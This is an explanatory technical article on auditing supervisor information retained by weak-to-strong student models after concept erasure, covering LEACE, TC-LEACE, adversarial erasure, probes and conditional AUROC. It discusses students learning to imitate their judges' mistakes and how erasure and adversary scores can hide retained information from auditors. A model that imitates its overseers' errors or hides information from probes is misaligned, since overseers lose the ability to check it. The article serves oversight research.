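# Auditing how much supervisor information a student model retains after erasure

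## The weak supervisor, the strong student and what erasure removes

In weak-to-strong generalization, a capable machine-learning model trains on the answers of a less capable one and ends up better at the task than its teacher. Researchers study it because they expect people to be in the teacher's position when AI systems outperform them. Human judges will then make mistakes in the training labels, and a system trained on those labels may learn to predict the judges' answers, including the mistakes, instead of the truth. Concept erasure, a neighbouring field, offers a possible remedy. Its methods change a model or its internal states so that a chosen variable can no longer be predicted from them. If developers use such a method to remove what a trained model has learned about its judge, they need an audit to measure how much is left.

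The *weak supervisor* is the less capable model or person. Its answer on an item, right or wrong, is the *weak label*. The *strong student* is the more capable model that trains on those labels.

### The experiment and its yardstick

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had a small language model stand in for the human judge, so that they could run the experiment with existing models. They began by fine-tuning the small model on correct answers (the ground truth) and letting it label examples it had not seen; those predictions are the weak labels. Next they fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model on the weak labels alone. Then they fine-tuned the large model a second time, now on the ground truth, to find out how well it does with good supervision. They call that last result the strong ceiling. With all three accuracies in hand they computed the *performance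 gap recovered*:

performance gap recovered = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

A student no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. On 22 language-processing tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap between its supervisor and the ceiling when the supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2. Recovery was close to zero on chess puzzles with the smallest supervisors, and usually around 10% for reward models, which predict which of two chatbot replies a person will prefer. An extra training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the weak label, raised median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap between supervisor and student.

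More recent scores are higher. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built AI agents that propose and test training methods for this problem. Anthropic reports that the agents scored 0.97 with small open-weights models, while two human researchers scored 0.23 after seven days. The headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* adds that the results then vanished in production. Even where a score near 1 holds up, it measures the student's answers on one test set and leaves open what the student's internal states contain.

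In an invented example, 2,000 audit items fall into two classes, yes and no, with 1,000 in each. The supervisor is right on 75% of them and makes 500 errors, 250 in each class. A *supervisor error* is an item on which the weak label differs from the ground truth. The student is right on 85%, so it makes 300 errors. The ceiling is 95%, so the performance gap recovered is (85 − 75) / (95 − 75) = 0.5.

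### The truth, or a model of the supervisor

Two different rules would have fitted that student's training labels. One is to give the correct answer, and the other is to give the answer the supervisor would give. If the training labels are as accurate as the audit labels, the rules agree on three items in four, and nothing in the data marks the remaining quarter. On that quarter the label is still the supervisor's answer, so answering correctly fits the training labels well but imitating the supervisor would fit them perfectly. The training objective therefore favors imitation. Burns and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, fitting the weak labels should end in perfect imitation and a performance gap recovered of zero.

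Real students do not go that far, and theorists are still working out why. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretraining has already given the large model a good representation of the task, so the labels only have to elicit it. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) proved a bound based on a related intuition, that the student improves on its teacher when it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes without making further errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) focuses on finite data. In its linear-regression setting, a student trained on *m* teacher-labelled inputs finds a solution inside an *m*-dimensional subspace, so it cannot copy the teacher exactly, even when the two models have the same form.

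On all of these accounts, imitation is difficult but possible, and how difficult depends on how regular the supervisor's errors are and how many labels the student sees. Burns and colleagues found that their own students copied some errors. They also warn that their set-up may understate the problem, because their students weren't pretrained to imitate small models, whereas a future system trained on human text will probably be very good at predicting what people say.

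The two rules can also coexist in one network. A student could carry a detailed model of the supervisor in its internal states and still output the truth. *Supervisor information* means anything in those states that helps predict the weak label beyond what the ground truth alone allows. In the invented case, a student that represented only the truth would still let an auditor predict 75% of the weak labels correctly. Audits therefore measure conditional leakage, which is how predictable the weak label is among items that share the same ground truth.

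### Probes

The basic instrument is the *probe*, a classifier trained to predict a chosen variable from the internal states of a model whose weights stay fixed. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure. An investigator runs a model, already trained on its own task, on a set of items and records the vector of numbers at some layer for each item. The probe, usually much smaller than the model, learns to map those vectors to a property of the items, and the investigator scores it on a dataset annotated with that property. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates and applies a cut-off; a nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can find patterns that no weighted sum captures.

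Burns and colleagues trained linear probes on the strong models to predict the ground truth. On a subset of their language tasks, a probe on the pretrained model averaged 72% accuracy, while full fine-tuning on the ground truth reached 82%. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels, the probe reached 78%. This was noticeably better than the weakly trained student's own answers, so the student's states contained linearly decodable information about the ground truth that its answers did not reflect.

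An audit of supervisor information uses the same tool, a probe, with the weak label as its target. Because of how some erasure methods work, the audit needs *fresh probes*, which are trained from scratch once erasure has finished and play no part in it.

### Three ways to erase

The oldest approach trains an adversary alongside the student. The adversary is a classifier that takes the student's internal states and learns to predict the unwanted variable, here the weak label. Its error signal flows backwards through the network as in ordinary training, except that a special layer flips its sign before it reaches the student. The adversary therefore gets better at predicting the weak label while the student's lower layers shift to make it worse. In effect those layers minimise

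task loss − λ × adversary loss,

where λ sets how hard they work against the adversary. If all goes well the adversary ends up guessing. But the student has only beaten that particular adversary, at that moment in its training. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues recount a result of Elazar and Goldberg on text classifiers: after such training, new adversaries could often recover the information that the old one had lost.

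LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) calculates its edit directly, without training an adversary. Its goal is *linear guardedness*, which means that no linear probe can predict a variable with a lower loss than a constant guess. This must hold for any convex loss function, including the cross-entropy that classifiers usually train on. The central theorem is that a set of internal states is linearly guarded exactly when every class has the same mean vector. For the weak label, the average state over items the supervisor labeled yes must equal the average over items it labeled no.

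If the classes share a mean, no linear probe can do better than one that gives the same output everywhere. Because the loss is convex, replacing a probe's output on each item with its average output over all items with the same weak label cannot raise the loss. Because the probe is linear, each average equals the probe's output at the class mean, so the averages are all the same when the classes share a mean. Conversely, if the best linear probe under cross-entropy ignores its input, the class means are equal. Belrose and colleagues derive this from the condition that the loss has zero slope in every weight at a minimum.

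Equal means amount to zero covariance between the label and every coordinate of the states, so erasure becomes a problem in linear algebra. Many edits solve it. LEACE picks the one that moves the states least, in mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here x is the student's state on one item and μ is the mean state over all items. W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the space so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. P projects onto the rescaled directions that covary with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula thus subtracts the part of each state that varies linearly with the label. For a label with two values, that part lies along a single direction, however many coordinates the state has.

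Belrose and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. Each state has two coordinates. The first is +1 or −1 at random, independent of the label. The second is the sum of the first coordinate and the label, which is also +1 or −1. This gives four equally likely states.

| State before | Label | State after LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +1 | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | +1 | (−1, −1) |
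| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1, −1) |

Before the edit, the class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so a linear probe can use the second coordinate to predict the label. On these numbers, the formula keeps the first coordinate and copies it into the second. Both means become (0, 0), and each remaining position holds one item of each label, so no probe, linear or otherwise, can distinguish the labels. Setting the second coordinate to zero would also have erased the label, but with a mean squared shift of 2 instead of LEACE's 1, because LEACE keeps the part of the second coordinate that the first predicts.

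The example is an easy case for the method because the first coordinate is unrelated to the label. A weak label, however, correlates with the truth, and a good student represents the truth. Suppose the states in the invented case consist of two numbers, the truth and the weak label, each coded +1 for yes and −1 for no. LEACE, aimed at the weak label, turns the second number into 0 and the first into the truth minus half the weak label. The 750 yes items that the supervisor got right move to 0.5 and the 250 it got wrong to 1.5; the no items move to −0.5 and −1.5. The mean is now zero for both weak labels, so the theorem holds and a logistic regression learns nothing about the weak label. Yet the four groups sit at four separate points, and a probe that can draw several boundaries recovers the weak label on all 2,000 items. Even a single cut-off at 1, set by hand, gets 62.5% of them right,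 because the guarantee covers the loss, not accuracy.

Nonlinear erasers are designed to close that gap. Some extend the linear methods with kernels, functions that compare states as if in a much larger space. Others spread out the states within each class until the classes lose their shape. LEOPARD, the method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025), learns a projection onto fewer dimensions that matches the classes' whole distributions as closely as possible, using a measure that is zero only when the distributions coincide.

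Erasing information that nonlinear probes can detect can also remove useful information. On a set of short biographies encoded by the language model BERT, a nonlinear probe identified the subject's gender 99.4% of the time before erasure. With 150 dimensions kept, LEOPARD reduced this to 55.9%, compared with 53.5% for guessing, but accuracy at predicting the person's occupation fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. With 50 dimensions kept, gender and occupation accuracy were both 54.1%. On BERT encodings of biographies from the same source, LEACE reduced occupation accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%, but its guarantee covered only linear probes. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no method can block every nonlinear probe without damaging the states unless its designers know in detail how the data arose. They note that, in the worst case, a network could store the information in something like encrypted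 form. An auditor cannot assume that an eraser's guarantee covers probes outside the class it was built for.

### What an audit asks

No published study seems to have erased supervisor information from a weak-to-strong student and then audited the result, so the evidence must come from concept erasure, probing and weak-to-strong experiments. The nearest attempt is a replication by EleutherAI on 21 language datasets, which tested several probe-based changes to weak-to-strong training and got generally negative results.

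An auditor wants to know whether a probe can still decode the supervisor's answer from the student's states, whether the student uses that information when it answers, and whether it repeats the supervisor's mistakes. Treating the answer to one of these questions as the answer to the others leads to several kinds of error.

Being able to decode a property from a model's states is weak evidence that the model uses it. As Belinkov stresses, a probe is trained separately from the model it examines, and its success establishes a correlation between the model's states and the property. He cites an experiment in which probes could still detect a property that never varied in the models' training data and so could not help with the task. To test for use, an auditor has to remove the information and check whether the student's outputs change.

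A student can use information about its supervisor without copying the supervisor's mistakes. The information might change only the student's confidence, or help it on items where the supervisor is reliable. The two can also make the same mistakes without the student modeling the supervisor, when both fail on the same hard items. But if the student's answers track the supervisor's errors, its internal states must hold something that predicts those errors, because the student computes its answers from those states. An auditor who finds matching errors and a probe at chance should suspect that the probe missed this information.

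Accuracy cannot replace any of these measurements. In the invented case, the student is wrong on 300 items and its supervisor on 500. The performance gap recovered would be 0.5 whether the supervisor also got all 300 of those items wrong or none of them.

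## Deciding what to probe for, against which baseline and on which data

An auditor looking for supervisor information can train probes to predict three targets. The first is the weak label itself. The second is the *error indicator*, which is 1 where the supervisor was wrong and 0 where it was right. The third is the weak label within each of the two classes of true answer, so that the truth doesn't vary among the items being probed.

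Among items with the same true answer, the weak label determines whether the supervisor made an error, and vice versa. In an invented audit set, the supervisor answered no on 250 of the 1,000 items whose true answer is yes, so a probe that finds those noes also finds the errors. Among the 1,000 items whose true answer is no, the errors are the 250 items the supervisor answered yes. The weak label and the error indicator carry different information only when an auditor pools the two classes, and then probing for either one can give misleading results.

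Auditors usually score such probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the probe scores a random positive item above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### What the truth alone predicts

If the student's states contain only the correct answer, a probe for the weak label can do no better than rank every true yes above every true no. In a random pair of items, one that the supervisor labeled yes and one that it labeled no, each label is correct with probability 0.75. Both are correct with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, in which case the probe ranks the pair correctly. The two items have the same true answer with probability 0.375, in which case the probe scores them equally, and a tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.5625 + 0.375/2 = 0.75, even though the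 states contain no information specific to the supervisor.

This is the *truth-only baseline*. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, give the general formula, for a task label and a private attribute that are associated with each other. Here the task label is the truth and the attribute is the weak label. They call the baseline the imputation ceiling:

ceiling = 1/2 + |β|/2

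β is the share of true yeses among the items that the supervisor labeled yes, minus the share among the items that it labeled no. In the invented case β is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. He and colleagues prove that if the states reveal nothing about the weak label beyond what the truth reveals, no probe of any kind can exceed the ceiling.

The idea comes from privacy research. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) compared attacks that use a trained model to infer a person's missing attribute with imputation, which guesses it from the person's other attributes without using the model. On census and hospital data, imputation did better than several published attacks.

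A probe with an AUROC of 0.75 may therefore be reading only the truth. The baseline can be lower, because real students represent the truth imperfectly. The student's answers are right 85% of the time, so a probe that could read only those answers would have an AUROC of 0.675 if the student's errors were unrelated to the supervisor's.

A score below 0.75 also doesn't show that the supervisor information is gone. When a student's states hold the truth and the weak label as two numbers, each +1 or −1, LEACE leaves only the truth minus half the weak label. A logistic regression fitted on that remaining number scores 0.5, and ranking all 2,000 items by it scores only 0.5625. But anyone who knows the true answer can recover the weak label on every item by subtracting the remaining number from the truth and doubling the result.

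Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026) relied on this kind of comparison in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*. They trained an image encoder to transmit whether a person in a photograph is smiling while hiding whether the person is male. The best guess from the smile label alone was 58.0% accurate on the hidden attribute. A nonlinear classifier with full access to the erased representation reached 54.8%, and they concluded that the representation reveals no more about the attribute than the smile prediction does. The comparison cannot establish this, because a classifier can fall below the baseline by losing the smile signal while still detecting the attribute within each smile group. The conclusion may still be right, since their eraser works separately within each group.

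Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's score does not help. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of a representation that encodes parts of speech only where a word's identity leaves them ambiguous. Ambiguous words are rare, so a probe on this representation scores lower than a probe on word identity, and the difference is negative even though the representation holds exactly the information that word identity lacks. The paper instead trains one probe on the baseline variable together with the representation and another on the baseline variable with zeros in place of the representation, then takes the difference between their scores. With the truth as the baseline variable, the score of a logistic regression on the erased student's number rises from 0.5 to 1.

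The choice between subtracting the baseline and conditioning on it also affects the results. In the language model ELMo, subtraction gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information in the first contextual layer and 0.16 in the second, while conditioning gave 0.22 and 0.20. Half of the drop measured by subtraction came from losing information that word identity already supplied.

He et al. condition on the true answer by comparing only items that share it. Their *conditional AUROC* is the probe's AUROC for the weak label within each truth class, averaged with weights proportional to the number of positive–negative pairs in the class. If the states carry no information about the weak label beyond the true answer, every score has an expected AUROC of 0.5 in both classes, so the baseline is again 0.5. Any excess is conditional leakage. The average can be 0.5 even when the probe does well in one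 class, so they recommend reporting each class separately.

### A linear probe can miss the error indicator

When the errors fall evenly on both classes, knowing the truth does not help to find them, so the truth-only baseline for the error indicator is 0.5. Any reading above 0.5 is then supervisor information, but a reading of 0.5 may mean very little.

Suppose a student's states hold the truth and the weak label as separate coordinates. Of the 500 supervisor errors, 250 sit at (1, −1) and 250 at (−1, 1), so their mean is (0, 0). The 1,500 correct items are split evenly between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so their mean is also (0, 0). By the equal-means theorem in *LEACE*, a linear probe for the error indicator is therefore at chance even before erasure, while a linear probe for the weak label on the same states makes no mistakes. Applying LEACE to the error indicator would leave the states unchanged,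 because they have no covariance with it. A nonlinear probe that multiplies the two coordinates recovers the indicator exactly, because the product is −1 on every error and +1 on every correct item.

If errors are unevenly split between yes and no items, a probe can predict them better than chance from the true answer alone. For example, if 400 of the 500 errors fell on yes items, the true answer would predict the error indicator with an AUROC of 0.70.

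Trained networks are rarely this tidy, and their layers may make the error indicator linearly readable as a by-product. The indicator is the exclusive-or of the truth and the weak label, so it is 1 when the two differ. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained small networks to compute the logical AND of every pair among 100 inputs, with three active at a time. For any two inputs, a linear read-out of the resulting neurons can approximate any truth table, including exclusive-or. But on the simplified neuron outputs that Newgas lists, exclusive-or needs read-out weights of up to 13.3 in size, against 4 for a single input. A probe with a penalty on large weights will therefore pick up the truth or the weak label more easily than the error indicator.

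The table shows the AUROC of fitted linear probes for four possible students in the invented case.

| What the states hold | Weak label, classes pooled | Weak label, one probe per class | Error indicator, classes pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth only | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Truth and weak label | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Truth and error indicator | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Truth minus half the weak label (after LEACE) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

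Only the per-class probes distinguish the student that retains no information about its supervisor from the three that retain all of it. A single linear probe with the truth as an extra input would miss the student that stores the error indicator, because an error means the supervisor said no in one class and yes in the other.

A fourth possible variable is the truth on the items where the two labels disagree. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. They scored probes trained on one set of answers only on items where Alice and Bob differ. An AUROC of 1 means the probe tracks the truth, and 0 means it tracks Bob's answers. This works well for testing a finished probe, but such items are a poor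 training set for a leakage probe. On the supervisor's errors the weak label is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe trained on those items alone could predict the label perfectly from the truth.

### Why the weak label is the wrong thing to erase

The same distinction applies to the eraser, which a developer might aim at the weak label across all items (global erasure) or only within each truth class. He et al. prove that these two aims conflict whenever the truth and the weak label are associated and the states keep a linear signal of the truth.

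Take any linear score of the states whose average within each class does not depend on the weak label. Let *a* be its average for true yeses and *b* its average for true noes. Items the supervisor labeled yes are 75% true yeses, so their average score is 0.75a + 0.25b. Items it labeled no average 0.25a + 0.75b. The difference is 0.5(a − b), or β(a − b) in general. Global linear guardedness requires this difference to be zero, so if β is not zero, *a* must equal *b*, and the score no longer separates yes from no.

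The erased number in the invented case shows how a score escapes this. Among items with the same weak label, true yeses and true noes still differ by 2 on average. To cancel the number's association with the weak label, LEACE has shifted the items labeled yes down by 1 relative to those labeled no, and that shift leaks information about the label.

Stronger erasers cannot avoid the conflict. He and colleagues also prove that if states are fully independent of the attribute but still carry information about the task, they must reveal something about the attribute within a task class. So a perfect eraser of the weak label must either destroy a weak-to-strong student's knowledge of the truth or leave conditional leakage.

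Their own eraser, TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE), removes only the directions in which the states covary with the attribute within a class. With two binary variables there are at most two such directions, and the same map applies to every item. In the invented case, TC-LEACE would turn the pair (truth, weak label) into (truth, half the truth). A pooled probe for the weak label would still reach 0.75, as it should, and the conditional AUROC would be 0.5.

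He and colleagues tested both erasers on embeddings, the vectors that a pretrained model computes from an image. In their main case, a hypothetical hospital shares embeddings of chest radiographs so that others can detect pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse. The protected attribute is whether the image shows a chest tube, a sign of past treatment. Of 19,237 images, 1,423 show a tube, and 1,253 of those also show a pneumothorax, so β is about 0.77 and the ceiling is 0.886.

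For each condition, they trained a logistic regression and a small neural network to detect tubes, and chose between them using validation data. The table gives AUROCs for embeddings from RAD-DINO, a model pretrained on chest radiographs.

| | Raw embeddings | After LEACE | After TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, classes pooled | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within diagnosis (conditional AUROC) | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
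| Tube, within diagnosis, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE passes two common audits. A linear probe scored on the images used to fit the eraser gets exactly 0.5, and the pooled score of 0.804 is below the ceiling. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the classifiers still ranked tube cases above the others 77.1% of the time, well above the noise level of 0.578 that He and colleagues had estimated. The pooled score would also have made TC-LEACE look leakier than LEACE, although the two have practically the same conditional AUROC and TC-LEACE preserves far more of the linear signal for pneumothorax. Neither method stops a neural network from recovering the erased information.

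Another eraser increased the leak. It subtracts the whole average difference between images with and without tubes, including the part the diagnosis explains. Across three image models, it raised the neural network's conditional AUROC by 0.066 to 0.142 over the raw embeddings.

This evidence comes from a single pair of labels, and one of the four groups, images that show a tube but no pneumothorax, has only 34 images per test fold. Some of the leakage after LEACE is sampling error in the eraser. When He and colleagues fitted the erasers to the same embeddings that they released, a logistic regression within the two diagnosis groups reached 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE, against 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. The proof predicts the remaining gap.

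The second test used four image models and 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, from the CelebA dataset of face photographs. After LEACE, conditional AUROCs averaged 0.860 to 0.900, and 91.5% to 97.3% of the original conditional leakage remained. Pooled and conditional scores differed by only about 0.003 on average because most of the pairs are weakly associated. In the most strongly associated third of the pairs, where β averages 0.226, the difference was 0.008 to 0.010. TC-LEACE's advantage for linear probes was also concentrated in these pairs, and over all pairs it was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

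Weak-to-strong audits are closer to the radiograph case. With balanced classes and equal error rates in both, a supervisor that is 75% accurate has a β of 0.5, and one that is 90% accurate has a β of 0.8. A pooled score becomes more misleading as the supervisor's accuracy rises.

### Which items do which job

Conditional AUROC requires a trusted true answer for every item it scores. An audit should use different items to fit the eraser, train the probes, choose among them and test the chosen probe.

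A LEACE eraser cannot be tested on the items used to fit it, because LEACE equalizes the class means on those items. On CelebA, a linear probe trained and scored on the fitting items got 0.5 every time, while linear probes on new images reached 0.538 to 0.554. Training a linear probe on the fitting items and scoring it on new ones does not help either, because the probe has no difference in means to learn from, even if the new items have one. He et al. therefore split the training part of each fold, giving 80% to the eraser and the task probes and 20% to the tube and attribute classifiers, and held out a tenth of each share for selection.

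An auditor needs separate items for selecting a probe, because the best of many useless probes looks useful. Suppose an auditor probes 32 layers that contain no supervisor information, tests each on the same 1,000 items and reports the highest AUROC. If the 32 results were independent, the highest would be about 0.54 on average. Layers of one network resemble one another, so the real inflation is smaller, but it still makes a false alarm more likely. Eid and colleagues used five disjoint sets: 20,000 items for the encoder, 10,000 for the attacking classifiers, and 5,000 each for validation, monitoring leakage during training and the final test.

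Related items should stay on the same side of every split. He et al. did this with all images of one person or patient, and for text the equivalent would be to keep rewordings of one question together. In a weak-to-strong audit, it also matters whether the student trained on an item. The student may have memorized individual weak labels for its training items, whereas on new items a probe can find only what the student has learned about its supervisor in general. Both are worth measuring, but a pooled figure would not separate them.

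In the invented case, all 2,000 audit items are test items, and the other three jobs need further items.

### How small a leak the test can detect

If a probe has learned nothing, its AUROC on *m* positive and *n* negative items varies around 0.5 with a standard error of

√((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

For one truth class, with 250 errors and 750 correct items, the standard error of the AUROC under chance is √(1,001 / 2,250,000), or about 0.021. A result must exceed 0.5 by about two standard errors, reaching roughly 0.54, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If the true AUROC is 0.54, the result will cross that threshold only about half the time, and weaker leakage will usually be missed. For an 80% chance of detection, the true AUROC must be about 0.56.

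Averaging the two classes reduces the standard error to 0.015 and the threshold to 0.53. Reaching 0.52 within a single class would take about 4,300 items with the same error rate. Accurate supervisors are harder to audit because they make few errors, which limits the precision of the comparison. With 50 errors among 1,000 items in one class, the standard error doubles to 0.042 and the threshold rises to 0.58.

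The formula covers only the sampling variation in the test items. To include the noise from training the probes, He and colleagues shuffled the attribute within each task class of the probes' training data, retrained the probes and measured conditional AUROC again. They took the 97.5th percentile over many repeats as the noise level, which was 0.523 for the faces but 0.578 for the radiographs, where one group had so few positives.

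A conditional AUROC above the threshold shows that the states predict the weak label beyond what the true label predicts, but not that the student has a model of its supervisor in particular. If the supervisor fails on long questions and the states encode length, a probe will find the errors by length. This still counts under the definition of supervisor information. An auditor who wants to exclude it can add length to the baseline variable, as Hewitt and colleagues condition on word identity.

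### When trusted labels are few

Weak-to-strong training exists because trusted labels are scarce, so an audit should use as few of them as it can. The four jobs need trusted labels to different degrees, so the audit can avoid using most of the thousands it would otherwise require.

Accurate trusted answers matter most for the test items. Wrong trusted answers put some items in the wrong class, so the truth varies within a class and predicts the weak label there. Suppose 5% of the trusted answers are wrong, independently of the supervisor's errors. A student whose states hold only the truth would then have a conditional AUROC of 0.56, which is over the threshold for one class of the invented case. If 1% were wrong, the AUROC would be 0.513, which the test could not distinguish from chance.

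The probe's training items need less reliable truth labels than its test items. The supervisor can label any number of new items, and an easily obtained source, such as the majority answer of several models, can supply a provisional truth for sorting them into classes. Sorting mistakes may weaken the probe, but they cannot cause a false alarm, because conditional AUROC on correctly labeled test items is expected to be 0.5 for any score if the states carry no information about the weak label beyond the truth. Likewise, a poor choice of probe only reduces sensitivity. Balancing the items so that each class contains as many supervisor errors as correct answers removes the association between truth and weak label from the training data. Elazar and Goldberg trained their attacking classifiers on data balanced in this way.

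An auditor with too few trusted items for a conditional test can still check whether a pooled probe scores above the ceiling. With balanced classes and evenly spread errors, the ceiling equals the supervisor's accuracy, and 400 trusted items are enough to estimate an accuracy of 75% to within about four percentage points. A pooled probe at 0.85 would then be clear evidence of conditional leakage, while one at 0.70 would be inconclusive.

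If the eraser works within truth classes, it is the part of the audit that needs the most trusted labels, because TC-LEACE must know both the true answer and the weak label for every item it is fitted to. He and colleagues estimate how much a linear eraser leaves behind because of sampling error alone. In rescaled coordinates, where the spread within a class is about 1 in every direction, the squared difference in means that remains is roughly (d − 1) / (np(1 − p)), where *d* is the number of dimensions, *n* the number of fitting items and *p* the share of positives. For states with 768 dimensions and a class of 1,000 items with 25% errors, a probe perfectly aligned with the remaining difference would reach an AUROC of 0.92. Lowering this to 0.60 would take about 32,000 items per class. He and colleagues treat these figures as a rough upper reference, since a real probe has to estimate the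 direction of the difference from its own limited data. Even so, a few hundred trusted labels are too few to fit such an eraser on large states. An auditor who finds linear leakage after erasure should check whether the fitting set was too small before concluding that the method is at fault.

An auditor who cannot get even the test set can rehearse the audit on tasks whose true labels a program can compute. One of the datasets of Mallen and colleagues consists of additions. Its true label records whether a stated sum is correct, and its mistaken label records whether the stated sum matches the correct one with its first digit raised by one. Both labels are easy to compute, so the auditor can fit erasers and test probes on as many items as needed. The rehearsal shows whether the procedure detects a known leak. It likely overestimates the procedure's sensitivity, because errors that follow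 a single rule are probably easier to find than a real supervisor's.

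## Training fresh probes on the finished student

Developers who erase by adversarial training already have a classifier that was trained throughout the run to predict the weak label from the student's states. Its final score is an unreliable audit, even if it is at chance, because the classifier and the student both keep changing as they train against each other.

Suppose the student stores the weak label in one coordinate, as +1 for yes and −1 for no. An adversary that reads positive as yes is right on every item, and its reversed error signal pushes the student to flip the sign. The adversary is then wrong on every item until it relearns the rule, and the sign flips again. Its accuracy over this cycle can average 50%, even though the student's states hold the complete label at every step. A probe trained on any single snapshot can recover the label just by learning which sign means yes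 at that point. The student may also keep the label in features that this adversary doesn't use, because nothing in the training pushes the student to remove them.

### An adversary at chance and a new classifier above it

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, measured the difference on Twitter messages. A small recurrent network turned each tweet into a vector, and a classifier predicted from the vector either the tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. At the same time, an adversary tried to predict the tweeter's race, gender or age group from the same vector. The adversary's error signal was reversed before it reached the recurrent network. Each label was split evenly, so guessing is right 50% of the time.

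After this training, they froze the recurrent network and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on its vectors. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same training and development tweets. With sentiment as the task and race as the hidden attribute, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0% after 50 epochs and the attacker's was 56.0%. The adversary ended near 50% for all four task and attribute pairs, and the table gives the attacker's accuracy for each, in percent.

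| Task and hidden attribute | Attacker, no adversarial training | Attacker, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, without and with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 67.4, 64.7 |
| Mention, race | 71.5 | 63.1 | 81.2, 81.5 |
| Mention, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 77.5, 75.6 |
| Mention, age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 74.7, 72.5 |

Adversarial training did remove something. For gender, however, it removed only 1.6 of the 10.1 points by which an attacker had beaten guessing.

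The leak was larger on 166,000 tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training, where the attacker for sentiment and race reached 59.7% accuracy. Overfitting doesn't explain the whole gap, because attackers trained on 90% of the adversary's own training tweets and scored on the other 10% still reached 58.1% to 64.3%. Rare words may be part of the explanation. Tweets that at least nine of ten attackers classified the same way contained rarer words than tweets on which the attackers split evenly, and Elazar and Goldberg suspect that these words received too few training updates to lose their association with one group. If that carries over to weak-to-strong students, supervisor information may survive longest on unusual kinds of question.

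They then tried to strengthen the adversary. For sentiment and race, increasing its hidden units from 300 to between 500 and 8,000 left the attacker at 56.2% to 58.1%, which was no improvement. Multiplying the reversed signal by 3 raised the attacker to 60.2%, and multiplying it by 5 left the sentiment classifier at chance. Using five adversaries at once lowered the attacker to 54.8%, but with ten the main task did not train. Restarting the adversary from new weights every few epochs gave no further improvement. For age, an adversary with 5,000 units finished within a point of chance, while the attacker reached 60.2%, more than the 59.4% it reached with no adversarial training.

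All these figures come from data in which the hidden attribute was unrelated to the task. Weak labels are always related to the truth, so a second set of experiments, in which Elazar and Goldberg skewed the training data, is closer to the weak-to-strong case. For example, in one dataset 80% of the positive tweets were by men and 80% of the negative ones were by women. The attacker's own data stayed balanced, so it could not use sentiment to predict gender. When the task was sentiment and the hidden attribute was race, the attacker predicted race with 73.5% accuracy without an adversary and 60.6% with one. With larger adversaries, its accuracy was higher, at 63.8% to 69.4%. Five adversaries reduced it to 58.6%, but task accuracy was 71.5%, compared with 79.5% without any adversary.

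Later erasure studies also trained fresh probes. In *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) proved that their adversarial method converges without leaking the protected attribute, assuming an adversary with optimal accuracy. Citing Elazar and Goldberg, they also trained a separate probing network after training. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) compared erasers across 119 settings by training a new two-layer network on each edited set of states. They describe the scores as measurements under one probing protocol, which do not guarantee that the erased concept cannot be recovered.

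### Linear erasers need new probes and new items

An audit should include a fresh probe even when the erasure method doesn't train an adversary. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) analyzes a filter that shrinks some coordinates of a language model's states without setting any to zero. A probe trained before the edit may fail afterwards, but a new probe can recover every earlier linear score by using larger weights. A penalty on large weights can hide the retained information, which is a reason to try several penalty strengths.

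If a logistic regression probe is trained on the same items used to fit the LEACE eraser, its best fit gives every coordinate a weight of zero. Every pair of items then ties, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5 regardless of how much supervisor information the student carries.

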